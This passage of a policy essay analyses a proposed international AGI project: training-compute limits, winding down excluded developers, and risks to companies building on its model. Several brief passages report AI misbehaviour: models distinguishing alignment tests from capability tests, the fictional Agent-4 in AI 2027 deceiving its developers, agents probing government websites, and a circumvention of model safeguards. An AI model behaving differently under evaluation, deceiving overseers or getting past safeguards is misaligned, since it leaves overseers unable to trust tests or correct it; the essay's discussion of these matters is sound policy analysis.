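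where the weights w₁ and w₂ reflect how much each contributes. It is hard to see how an official could use this in a licence, since a customer can decide to spend a hundred times more on a question long after the training is over.

Limiting the speed of computing sites is more practical. Aguirre (2025) wants to cap the compute used for running models as well as for training them, with a speed limit of 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. *A Narrow Path* sets the limit at 10^19. An outsider could still run a legal model, but only at a limited scale.

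### Adding a test of the model

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities than their training FLOP. They use FLOP because a developer knows the size of a run in advance, whereas nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A sensible licence would use a FLOP threshold to identify the runs officials should review, and tests during and after training to decide whether the developer may continue or release the model.

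Intelsat for AGI would require the developer of any training run above 10^27 FLOP to show that its model is not gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. This is the right concern, because an outsider with such a model could improve its algorithms much faster than the treaty assumed, but the ability is very hard to measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the evidence in July and found self-reported productivity gains of about two to four times, with strong warnings attached to both figures. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as many lines of code with its Mythos model, but lines of code are a poor measure of research output. In one survey, 4 of 18 respondents thought an early version of Mythos could replace a junior researcher after three months of work on the tools around it. A company and an inspector could honestly disagree from this evidence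 about whether the ability was "meaningful".

Tests also have to work on a developer that wants to pass, which could put little effort into drawing out the model's best performance. The model might also behave differently when tested. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study in which recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looked fake. This makes a passing result harder to trust, though it doesn't show that models deliberately fail capability tests.

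Perplexity is another way to measure the model instead of the compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes it as a common yardstick for developers. A perplexity limit wouldn't loosen as pretraining algorithms improved, because a better algorithm would lower the model's perplexity. But developers could cheat it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that somebody could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z and so predicted ordinary text badly. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and would use it alongside other measures.

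### Lowering the line

If better algorithms make training *a* times more efficient each year, officials can hold effective compute steady by dividing the limit by *a* each year. With *a* = 3, a limit of 10^27 operations would fall to about 1.1 × 10^26 after two years and 1.2 × 10^25 after four. An outsider could at first train a model with as much compute as Grok 4, but after four years the limit would be too low to train another GPT-4.

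All three plans allow the training limits to change. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower their threshold as algorithms improved, and Intelsat for AGI could change its own at any time. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. Some power to change the limits seems necessary because progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress in one step.

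A training limit that starts low leaves little room to lower it further. MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations would fall to 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 chips can do a 10^22 run in a week. To keep lowering the training limit after that, officials would also have to lower the chip limit, first to eight and eventually far enough to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try, which is their main reason for also restricting research into better algorithms.

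If the limit on training compute fell over time, small developers would have to apply for permission to do work that had needed none the year before. It is unclear exactly how many small developers there are, since Epoch AI warns that the number of published models above 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times its own projections. If the limit fell exactly as fast as algorithms improved, models from outside the project would stop getting better, and customers who wanted a better one would have to get it from the project. If the limit stayed the same, independent models would keep improving and the project's lead would shrink.

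Most of these effects would come later if the limit started high. If the limit were divided by 3 every year (a = 3), it would take just over six years to fall from 10^27 to 10^24, where it would start to restrict small laboratories and universities. With a = 10, Epoch AI's best guess, it would take three years.

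## Shutting down frontier training at an excluded company

An excluded company that trained frontier models before the joint project began would probably have to stop training them. The most complete way to stop is a wind-down, in which the company permanently ends frontier training and gives up or locks away whatever would let it start again. The company may survive, for instance by selling access to its existing models.

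A pause is different because the company keeps everything and intends to resume. OpenAI halted frontier training twice in 2026. After the first halt, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had moved resources towards safety. The second came in September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it expected to pause again and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that OpenAI itself would judge.

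The September halt suggests that a big developer can stop training at short notice if it wants to. It is weak evidence about a forced and permanent shutdown, because OpenAI chose the date and its investors could still expect better models later.

In a merger, the project carries on the company's work, but in a bankruptcy, a court sells the company's assets to repay its creditors, and the buyer may well want to continue training. If a company ran out of money while winding down, the weights that officials wanted to lock away could be auctioned to such a buyer, who could keep training unless the restrictions also applied to them.

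### Runs in progress

Stopping a training run is technically easy. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, because chips fail during long runs. When a run stops, the last checkpoint stays on disk and the company loses very little work.

That makes a stopped run easy to resume. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips work for 100 days. If officials stopped the run on day 90, the company could finish it from the checkpoint in ten days with the same chips, or in 100 days with a tenth of them.

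Advance notice would also give the company a reason to hurry. The MIRI draft treaty gives governments 120 days to bring large groups of chips into monitored sites. The ban on big runs would already apply, but inspectors might not have reached every site. In 120 days, the same 100,000 chips could do about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to train a frontier model. Scher and colleagues mention a faster schedule that would bring sites with more than 100,000 chips under monitoring in the first ten days. Ten days is still enough for 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, probably more than GPT-4 needed. Officials would do better to stop the largest runs on the first day and inventory the chips afterwards.

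Inspectors could check that a run had stopped by measuring the site's power use, heat and network traffic. Training keeps thousands of chips busy at once and constantly exchanging data, which produces quite different readings from answering customers' questions.

### Checkpoints and unreleased models

The company could delete its checkpoints and unreleased models, sell them to the project, or seal them. Sealing a model could mean encrypting the files and splitting the key between the company and the project, so that neither could open them alone. An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of each file to detect any later change. But no inspection can prove that nobody kept another copy.

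Deleting old models can destroy useful evidence. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast, describes a leading American company, OpenBrain, that suspects its model Agent-4 of deceiving its staff. Researchers isolate copies the company had saved one and two weeks earlier, ask each the same questions and catch them in contradictory lies.

The same story illustrates the risk of keeping old weights. After shutting down Agent-4, OpenBrain builds a replacement from the pretrained weights of an older model, Agent-2, and has it running within about a month. A company with a sealed model would have a similar head start if it got the model back.

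The MIRI draft would allow up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on an older model. The 100,000 chips in the example could do that in about 42 minutes. This allowance would be enough for repairs and small updates, but not to finish an interrupted frontier run.

The draft's training rules don't cover a company's private use of a model it has trained but never released. An excluded company could finish its best model just before the deadline, keep it in-house and use it to look for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model could substantially automate AI research, officials would have to control its use as well as further training. They judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously require this. That judgement looks weaker now that developers report large productivity gains from their own models.

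### Code and know-how

A company's training code includes the software that coordinates the chips, the methods for cleaning data and the records of which experiments failed. The company could sell this to the project or store it securely. Under the MIRI draft, it could not sell its most advanced methods to another developer outside the project, because governments would have to stop anyone from sharing prohibited research.

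Checking this would be very difficult. Inspectors could audit the company's code storage and look at who had opened which files, but they couldn't inspect what its researchers remember. (Where those researchers may work next is a separate problem.)

Sealed code does go out of date as algorithms improve, but it would still be good enough to reproduce the company's last frontier model.

### Chips and buildings

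Chips are the easiest of these assets to check and probably the most expensive to leave idle. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so 100,000 of them cost roughly $3.1 billion. If they last four years, they lose about $2 million in value a day, whether or not anyone uses them.

The company could keep running its finished models for customers. The MIRI draft lets large data centres stay in place and in private hands, as long as inspectors can confirm that the chips are doing permitted work. Scher and colleagues point out that, with current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore require slower cables, which would let the company serve customers but make large-scale training impractical. They could also rerun a sample of the company's declared jobs and compare the results.

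This works less well for reinforcement learning, where much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks. An inspector could find it hard to tell a model attempting tasks for training from one answering customers. The company would still need to update the weights, but it could do that on a small part of the site.

The company could also sell its chips, but the buyer would need permission to use them. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice of any transfer, as well as prior approval. If several companies closed at once, the joint project might be the only buyer allowed to run very large clusters, and it could offer a low price.

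If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the company would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Broken chips would count as working until their destruction was certified, so the company couldn't report a thousand chips as broken and secretly move them elsewhere.

Buildings last longer than chips, so the company may still owe rent after its chips are obsolete. It could sublet the space to the project or a cloud business. If neither wanted it, the landlord and its lenders would lose money when the company stopped paying. Electricity bills are an easy way to check whether a supposedly empty building is in use, since an empty one wouldn't draw 100 megawatts.

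*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts spending by America's biggest technology companies in 2026 at about $670 billion. Much of the computing capacity would still be useful if frontier training stopped, because these companies also rent computers to other businesses. Losses are most likely at sites built for one developer's training runs, especially those far from other customers.

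Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could bring chips under central control through the Takings Clause of the Constitution, which requires compensation when the government takes private property. Compensation would help a company recover the value of its chips, but it is much less clear whether it would cover the profits from models the company never got to train.

### Customers, lenders and shareholders

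A company could keep selling its existing models for some time. Scher and colleagues say that services such as the current versions of ChatGPT should continue. Customers would have time to switch, which matters to a hospital or bank that has built software around one model. Inspectors could compare the company's sales with the computing it used, because a large unexplained gap might indicate hidden training.

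An excluded company's income from its old models would shrink as customers moved to the project's better model. If the project didn't offer API access, the old models could remain profitable for years.

Lenders have a claim on that income, and often on the chips too. They might prefer a quick sale to a slow wind-down, particularly if chip prices were falling. Shareholders would be in a worse position, because much of a frontier company's valuation reflects models it hasn't built yet. The company could pay them dividends from its old models' income, or give them shares in the project if the project agreed. Auditors could check the accounts for large payments to cloud providers or chip sellers for computing the remaining business didn't need.

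### The forced consolidation in *AI 2027*

One of the two endings of *AI 2027* includes a forced shutdown of several companies, though Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend the course they describe. By November 2027, OpenBrain has slowed down to make its models safer, and its Chinese rival DeepCent is catching up. The American president wants to protect what remains of the American lead and negotiates with the heads of the other American companies.

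The president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's.

The companies' leaders make this possible by not suing and by accepting token payments for their chips instead of holding out for enormous ones. In return, the leaders and much of their staff join OpenBrain, where a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials is in charge.

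The token payments seem the least plausible part. A chief executive gets a place on the committee, but a pension fund that owns shares gets only part of a very small payment. Shareholders would have a strong reason to sue even if the chief executive didn't, and lawyers already disagree about how far the act reaches. Real companies would probably bargain much harder over price.

Even if the companies cooperate fully, the consolidation also leaves a lot of American compute outside OpenBrain. In the scenario, the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute, but OpenBrain can easily absorb only 50% of the world's total. The other 20%, as much as OpenBrain had at the start, is in small clusters, in critical services, or in places that would be too hard to secure. No single rival controls it, so it is less threatening than the same amount would be under one rival.

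This combines a wind-down with a merger. The five projects end, but their people and chips go to the winning project, so the shutdown strengthens it as well as removing its competitors. If a company simply closed, its researchers would have to look for other work.

China's consolidation in the scenario is more gradual. The companies at first share only ideas while they finish their current work, and later in the year they share weights and divide tasks between data centres. This wastes less of the training already under way, but it would be a poor model for a joint project that needed outside training to stop quickly.

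Both consolidations are national. American and Chinese diplomats consider merging their research into one international project, but the merger doesn't happen because neither side trusts the other enough.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany closed its expensive, privately owned nuclear plants by law. In 2001 the government and the electricity companies agreed to cap the total electricity each plant could produce from January 2000 onwards. A 2002 law put the caps into effect, according to the Federal Constitutional Court (2020). A plant had to close when it had used up its allowance, but its owner could transfer unused allowance to a newer plant.

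In 2010 a new government increased the allowances, which gave plants about 12 more years of operation on average. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, parliament reversed the increase and gave every plant a fixed closing date. This meant some plants would have to close before they had used their original allowances.

The companies went to court. The Federal Constitutional Court found the 2011 law mostly constitutional, but ruled that it partly violated the right to property (*The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2016). In the full judgment, the court objected that the law kept two companies from using up substantial parts of their 2002 allowances within their own groups (Federal Constitutional Court, 2016). It also held that the constitution can, under certain conditions, protect owners who invest expecting the law to stay the same.

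Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) records that it never took effect and that the violations still needed a remedy. The government finally settled with the companies in 2021. According to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*, the payments were:

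| Company | Payment |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1.425 billion |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| E.ON | €42.5 million |

The government paid about €2.4 billion in total, which covered lost output, at €33.22 per megawatt-hour, and wasted investment. A large reactor produces about 11 million megawatt-hours a year, so a lost year of operation was worth about €365 million at this rate.

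In return for the money, the companies also agreed to end all their legal proceedings over the phase-out and to start no new ones, according to the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. NEI Magazine reports that this included an international arbitration case that the Swedish company Vattenfall had brought against Germany.

The fixed dates were not quite final either. Germany's economy ministry listed Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2 as the last nuclear plants to close, with a legal deadline of 31 December 2022 (BMWK, 2021), but the country kept them running until April 2023 because of the energy crisis.

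An AI version of the allowances would work better for running old models than for training, because electricity is gone once it is used, whereas a company keeps the weights from training. Officials could give each excluded company a fixed amount of computing for serving customers and let it sell whatever it didn't need. Investors would then know roughly how much business remained.

Germany's 2010 increase also encouraged companies to invest, so its reversal a year later gave them another reason to demand compensation. A joint project that promised an outside developer a training licence and then withdrew it might face similar claims, though the outcome would depend on each country's law.

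The timing would be much worse for AI, because the settlement came ten years after the 2011 law and AI chips typically last only a few years. The amounts would probably be larger too, since one per cent of the $670 billion spent in 2026 is more than twice the German settlement.

### Whether the company has really stopped

A closed reactor is hard to restart in secret because restarting it takes fuel, specialised staff and long, visible work. A closed AI programme can restart much faster. The times below are rough estimates based on an example run of 100 days on 100,000 chips.

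| What the company keeps | What it still needs | Time to a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Day-90 checkpoint, staff, code and chips | Nothing | 10 days |
| Finished models, staff, code and chips | A new run | 100 days, or less if it builds on an old model |
| Finished models, staff and code | Chips | Time to get the chips, plus up to 100 days |
| Chips only | Staff, code and data | Probably more than a year |

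A company that stops frontier training but keeps its weights, staff and chips has done little more than pause. Giving up the chips makes the shutdown much more convincing, though the company could still rent others or move somewhere with looser rules.

Scher and colleagues deliberately accept some of this risk. They concede that a country with existing chips might break the agreement quickly, while rebuilding the chips and their supply chain from nothing might take a decade or more. They still prefer monitoring to destruction because people could go on using existing AI services. Another reason to keep some capacity is that the joint project might fail or its members might fall out, and companies that had destroyed everything couldn't then offer an alternative.

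But the ability to restart also reduces the project's lead. If an excluded company could resume within ten days, the project would depend on inspectors noticing almost at once. Inspections would have to continue for as long as the company kept both weights and chips. There is a precedent for such long inspections in the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, which allowed 13 years of inspections at former production sites.

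## Building products on the project's model

A company that has to stop frontier training could still sell AI products by paying for access to the joint project's model and building on it. Such companies make up the application layer, the part of the industry that turns general-purpose models into products for particular users. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes four layers, in which applications depend on models, models on cloud computing, and cloud computing on chips.

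An excluded frontier developer would start with many customers. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, about 50 million of them paying, according to Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. If the project left OpenAI out, the company could try to run ChatGPT on the project's model, but it would pay the project's price for every free answer instead of only the cost of running its own model. OpenAI would probably cut some of the free service.

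### What an application company owns

A company that sells an assistant to law firms, for example, has contracts with the firms and a brand they trust. It has data, such as records of which drafts the lawyers accepted and which they rewrote, and workflow software that finds the right documents, checks the citations and sends a draft to a partner for approval. It may also have versions of a model fine-tuned on that data for legal writing.

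The coding tool Windsurf is a real example. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) credits the product's appeal to its understanding of a customer's existing code, its interface and its security approvals, and concedes that "it is not hard to build a model wrapper". Windsurf had reason to play down the model's importance, having just lost access to the one it recommended.

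### Losing one supplier among several

By April 2025 Windsurf had annual revenue of about $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for $3 billion. In June Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting off nearly all its direct capacity for the Claude 3 models, although Windsurf had offered to keep paying. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan confirmed that the reported takeover was the main reason and also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

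Windsurf survived the cut-off. It bought some Claude capacity from other companies, discounted Google's Gemini model by a quarter, and let customers use their own Anthropic accounts. Some frustrated users still left. The OpenAI deal then collapsed, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders, and Cognition bought the rest. By mid-July paying users had direct access to a newer Claude model.

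All of those workarounds depended on another supplier or another route to the same model. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that three companies sold almost 90% of the models that businesses bought in 2025, and argues that cutting off a customer doesn't work well when the customer can switch to an equally good rival. If a joint project were the only source of frontier models, a company in Windsurf's position would have to use a clearly worse model.

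### Price

Model prices have been falling quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic planned to charge $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview, then its strongest model (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Mythos 5.2, released in November, starts at $8. Some of the fall must come from cheaper computing, but competition also matters. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* predicts that six or more frontier developers could sharply reduce profits on models and leave most of the value in the products built on them.

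A single supplier wouldn't face that pressure. The most it could charge would depend on what its customers could use instead. Suppose people will pay 9 for a task done with the project's model and 6 for the same task done with an older open-weight model. The older model costs the app maker 2 per task to run, and its other costs are 2 in both cases. It earns 6 − 2 − 2 = 2 with the older model and 9 − a − 2 with the project's, where a is the access price. It will therefore pay for access only if

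9 − a − 2 ≥ 2, so a ≤ 5.

If the app maker had no usable alternative, the project could charge up to 7 before the app maker started losing money. The project's lead would also matter, because the further ahead its model was, the less people would pay for the older one.

### Permitted uses

Anthropic's Mythos models show how a supplier can sell its best model to some customers and not others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) couldn't apply for access. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) told organisations on the approved list to expect a call from their account team.

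The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security software. A smaller competitor outside the group had to defend its customers with a weaker model. Anthropic had reasonable safety grounds for restricting access, but the restriction still gave the partners a competitive advantage.

Access has become more orderly since then. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, an older and weaker model often answers requests that the safeguards flag as risky. Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific work and Mythos 75.3%, so most customers probably lose little, but a company that makes drug-discovery software could lose a lot.

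A joint project would almost certainly have similar rules, since preventing dangerous uses is one of its purposes. But a company it turned down could not try another frontier supplier with a different policy.

### Depth of access

An application company could get API access alone, API access with fine-tuning, or the model's weights. With the API alone, it can change its instructions and the documents it sends, but not the model. With fine-tuning, the company sends in training examples, and the supplier trains and hosts an adapted copy. The company keeps its examples but loses the adapted model if the supplier closes the account.

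Having the model's weights would end this dependence, but weights would be the hardest form of access to get. MacAskill's draft for Intelsat for AGI would require a two-thirds vote to release them and give countries in good standing only restricted API access. Fine-tuning access is more plausible, though the project would have to check that each adapted copy still refused dangerous requests. The draft doesn't mention fine-tuning or any other terms for app makers.

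Privacy could be a problem too. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days by default, to look for misuse. A foreign bank might accept that from a private company but not from a body in which the US government holds most of the votes.

### Continuity of service

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Officials apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could find.

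Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology executives asked the government to reverse the order, arguing that it had taken the best models away from the people defending software. Birchall (2026) writes in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* that European customers had no warning and no way to appeal. Marc Warner, chief technology officer of the consulting firm Accenture, said that almost nobody had taken the possibility seriously.

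Customers could still use Anthropic's older models or switch to OpenAI. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved customers, at the government's request. Having two suppliers protects customers less if the same government can limit access to both.

Under a joint project, the governments that could order a suspension would also own the supplier. In MacAskill's draft, deciding when to deploy a model would take a two-thirds vote, but it isn't clear whether withdrawing one would. If withdrawal counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could cut off every customer with its 52% of the vote. An application company would want a rule that kept the previous model running whenever the project withdrew a new one.

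### Competition from the project's own products

AI developers increasingly compete with the companies that buy their models. Cursor, a coding tool, relied largely on Anthropic's models when Anthropic launched its own tool, Claude Code, in 2025. By early 2026 Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service", which Brookings reads as covering applications as well as rival models. In January 2026 Anthropic also blocked Elon Musk's xAI from using Claude through Cursor, so companies that use a model through another company's product can lose access as well.

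A supplier can use a price squeeze against its competitors instead of cutting off their access. It raises the price of access and lowers the price of its own product until the difference is too small to cover its competitors' other costs. Suppose the project charges 8 per task for access, sells its own app at 9 per task, and spends 3 per task running the model. A competitor that matches the app's price has 1 per task left to cover its other costs, while the project has 6.

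| Per task | Independent app | Project's app |
|---|---|---|
| Price to the user | 9 | 9 |
| Cost of the model | 8 | 3 |
| Other costs | 2 | 2 |
| Profit | −1 | 4 |

The independent company loses 1 on every sale even if its app is as good as the project's and costs the same to run. If it raises its price to 10 to break even, its customers can switch to the project's app.

The project might not gain from such a squeeze. If it charged 7 for access, it would earn 7 − 3 = 4 on each task the independent company sold, the same as on a sale of its own. A squeeze makes more sense if the project wants the users and their data, or expects to raise its price once the competitors have gone. A contractor might have a stronger motive. If the project kept the access fees but the contractor kept the app's profits, the contractor would gain from every customer its competitors lost.

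Companies that build products on other developers' models may already be feeling a squeeze. A $200-a-month Claude Code subscription can use about $5,000 of computing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*, and Cursor can't easily match that. According to Parekh's *AI*, Claude subscriptions also stopped covering use through outside tools such as OpenClaw in April 2026, and OpenClaw's users now have to pay extra. But Willison found that business customers have paid API prices for the developers' own coding tools since April. The discounts and restrictions are weak evidence of a plan to drive out competitors, because heavy discounts are also a normal way to win users in a new market, and flat-rate plans lose money when software agents run all day.

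### Equal terms, separation and price caps

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a law requiring model suppliers to treat similar customers alike in price, speed, reliability and access to new versions. The supplier's own apps would count as customers. Suppliers could still sell different tiers of service, but could not charge a customer for switching to another model or use what they learned from an app to compete with it. Ramzanali and Rajan say the law would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf.

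Equal access prices wouldn't stop the squeeze in the table, though. If the project charged its own app division 8 like everyone else, the division would lose 1 per task on paper, but the project as a whole would still make 4. A regulator would also have to require that the division could cover its costs at the access price the project charges, which would mean the project either sells the app for at least 10 or charges no more than 7 for access.

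The proposed law also has exceptions for foreign adversaries, companies the government lists as security risks, and compliance with legal orders. These are sensible for a private supplier, but with a government project they might cover most of the refusals customers feared, and the law would have allowed the June 2026 suspension.

Another remedy is to ban the project from selling apps, which would remove most of its reason to disadvantage companies that build on its model. Brookings opposes such a ban for private AI companies because they bring unusual skill to products like coding tools. A ban would also be hard to define. If a lawyer can ask the model to review a contract, the project is already competing with the makers of legal software. And a ban wouldn't stop the project from charging everyone a high price for access.

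Regulated prices deal with that directly, but they depend on guesses about demand. Suppose running the model costs 3 per task and the regulator adds 2 towards the cost of training. At an access price of 5, the app maker in the example earns 2. If customers use the model half as much as expected, the training share doubles to 4, the access price has to rise to 7 and the app maker's profit disappears. Setting the price too low would leave the project short of money for its next model.

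### What American courts require

American antitrust law would probably not help much. A company can usually refuse to sell to its competitors, even if it is a monopoly. In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Trinko* (2004), a customer complained that Verizon gave competing phone companies poor service on its network. A telecoms law required Verizon to share the network, but the US Supreme Court held that breaking that duty did not in itself violate antitrust law.

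The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a large ski company ended a joint lift ticket with a smaller rival. Under this exception, a monopolist may break the law if it ends a profitable, voluntary arrangement in order to destroy a competitor. The court in *Trinko* put that case "at or near the outer boundary" of liability (Collins, 2014). Collins lists a discriminatory refusal to supply as only "perhaps" another exception.

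Windsurf's case looks a bit like *Aspen Skiing*, since Anthropic ended an existing arrangement with a customer that was willing to pay. But Anthropic had several strong rivals and was hardly a monopolist. A joint project would be a monopolist, so a customer it cut off could more easily meet the monopoly requirement. A start-up that the project had never agreed to supply would have a much weaker claim.

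The leading case on price squeezes is *linkLine*, from 2009, in which small internet providers sued a phone company that sold them wholesale connections. According to WilmerHale's *Pacific Bell v. linkLine*, the Supreme Court ruled that a squeeze is not a separate ground for a claim. A competitor has to show that either the wholesale price or the retail price is unlawful by itself. In the table, the project could charge 8 for access if it had no duty to sell, and its retail price of 9 is well above its cost of 5, so the independent company would probably lose in court.

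Even a good claim might never get a hearing, because international organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits in their members' courts. The founding treaty would need to include the duty to supply and a tribunal where a private company could enforce it, but MacAskill's draft includes neither.

### Thriving customers or tenants at will

Application companies could do very well under a joint project. A much stronger model would make new products possible, and the companies would no longer have to spend money on frontier training. If every app maker paid the same high access price, they could pass most of it on to users. A government body might also be slow to build good competing products. Intelsat's rules against price discrimination offer a little encouragement. According to Forethought, they meant that when competition pushed Intelsat's prices down in rich countries, it had to lower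 them in poor countries too. But competition started those price cuts, and the AI project would be designed to prevent competition.

The pessimistic view is that the project could cut off these companies' access to its model at any time. A company could own its customers, data and workflow and still lose its business within a week. Investors would pay less for such a company, and it would hesitate to spend years on a product that the project could copy. Many businesses accept this kind of risk anyway. In one survey that Birchall cites, 43% of organisations said cost and performance mattered more to them than keeping AI under domestic control.

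The pessimists seem closer to right about companies with no fallback, so the limit on outside training matters even to companies that never train a model. If outsiders could still train up to 10^27 FLOP, an application company that lost access could move to a decent independent model, and the project would have to take that into account when pricing its own. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the fallback would be whatever models already existed, and these would fall further behind the project's model every year.

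## Developers of domain-specific models

An excluded company could avoid depending on the project's API by training its own models for a single field, such as protein structure or medical scans. Most proposals would allow this. The company's prospects would depend on how officials distinguished specialist models from general ones, and on whether the project's general model could do the same job better.

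### What makes a model domain-specific

A domain-specific model usually learns from one field's data, does a small range of tasks and leaves decisions to its users. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, learned from known protein sequences and structures. It predicts the structures of other proteins, and biologists decide what to do with the predictions.

Many systems only partly fit the domain-specific category. A self-driving car has one task but acts on its own all the time. A language model is trained on a narrow task, predicting the next word, but becomes general because, as Aguirre points out, predicting text well takes many different skills. A contract-checking tool may have one job but run on a model trained on much of the internet.

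Fairly small systems can drive with reasonable reliability, but Aguirre notes that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to become safe enough. Developers of self-driving cars therefore have good reason to make their models broader even though the task stays the same.

Aguirre also suggests predictability as a dividing line. A top chess program can make moves no human expected, but it will only play chess. Nobody can list a general model's abilities in advance.

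### The exemptions on offer

Hausenloy and colleagues write that MAGIC would allow "narrow AI models to flourish". They argue that models below the frontier act under supervision and that people can largely control them. But the plan bans training runs by size and has no separate exemption for narrow models, so it would allow a small chatbot but prohibit a medical-imaging model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP.

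The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body approve "carveouts" for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that seem safe. A carveout could even allow training runs above the 10^24 ban if officials supervised them. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, it could make approval the default. The United States and China could each veto a carveout, so a German maker of medical software would need both governments to accept it.

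Scher and colleagues treat research separately. Under their rules, work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

Aguirre has the most developed test. He thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine three properties:

- **Autonomy**: the system can do long tasks or take consequential actions without much human oversight, or someone could easily make it do so.
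- **Generality**: it has a wide scope, does things its developer didn't specifically train it to do, and can learn new tasks.
- **Intelligence**: it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

The table applies his definitions to four systems. He classifies most of the entries himself.

| System | Strong autonomy | Strong generality | Strong intelligence |
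|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-4 | No | Yes | No |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | If it drives as well as an expert |
| MuZero, a game-playing program | No | Yes | Yes |

A developer whose system was strong in one property could train it freely, though it might need official approval before release. If the system were strong in two, the developer would have to register the training and pass independent audits before release. If it were strong in all three, the developer would need approval before training began. Aguirre would also make developers of such systems liable for any harm, whether or not they were at fault. A developer of a specialized model could avoid this liability by showing an agency or an accredited auditor that the model had a fixed and quite limited set of tasks.

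Aguirre's entry for MuZero looks doubtful. MuZero learned Go, chess and dozens of video games, but it had to train separately for each one, and his definition of narrow AI includes systems that need retraining for new tasks. If the person who wrote the test can depart from his own definition, a company and its regulator could also disagree about how to apply it.

EU law already has to distinguish general-purpose models from narrower ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its guidelines give two indications that a model is general-purpose: it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The law firm Freshfields explains that a model that only transcribes speech or sharpens images doesn't count as general-purpose even if it meets both criteria, while a smaller model can count if it is competent at a wide range of tasks.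 This seems better than a FLOP limit alone, but it requires officials to examine the model.

### Proteins and particle collisions

Many specialist models take far less compute to train than frontier models. Aguirre puts AlphaFold's training compute at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's, which makes it roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP. The 16 chips anyone could keep under the MIRI draft could do that much computation in about three and a half hours. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, AlphaFold would be well below every proposed limit.

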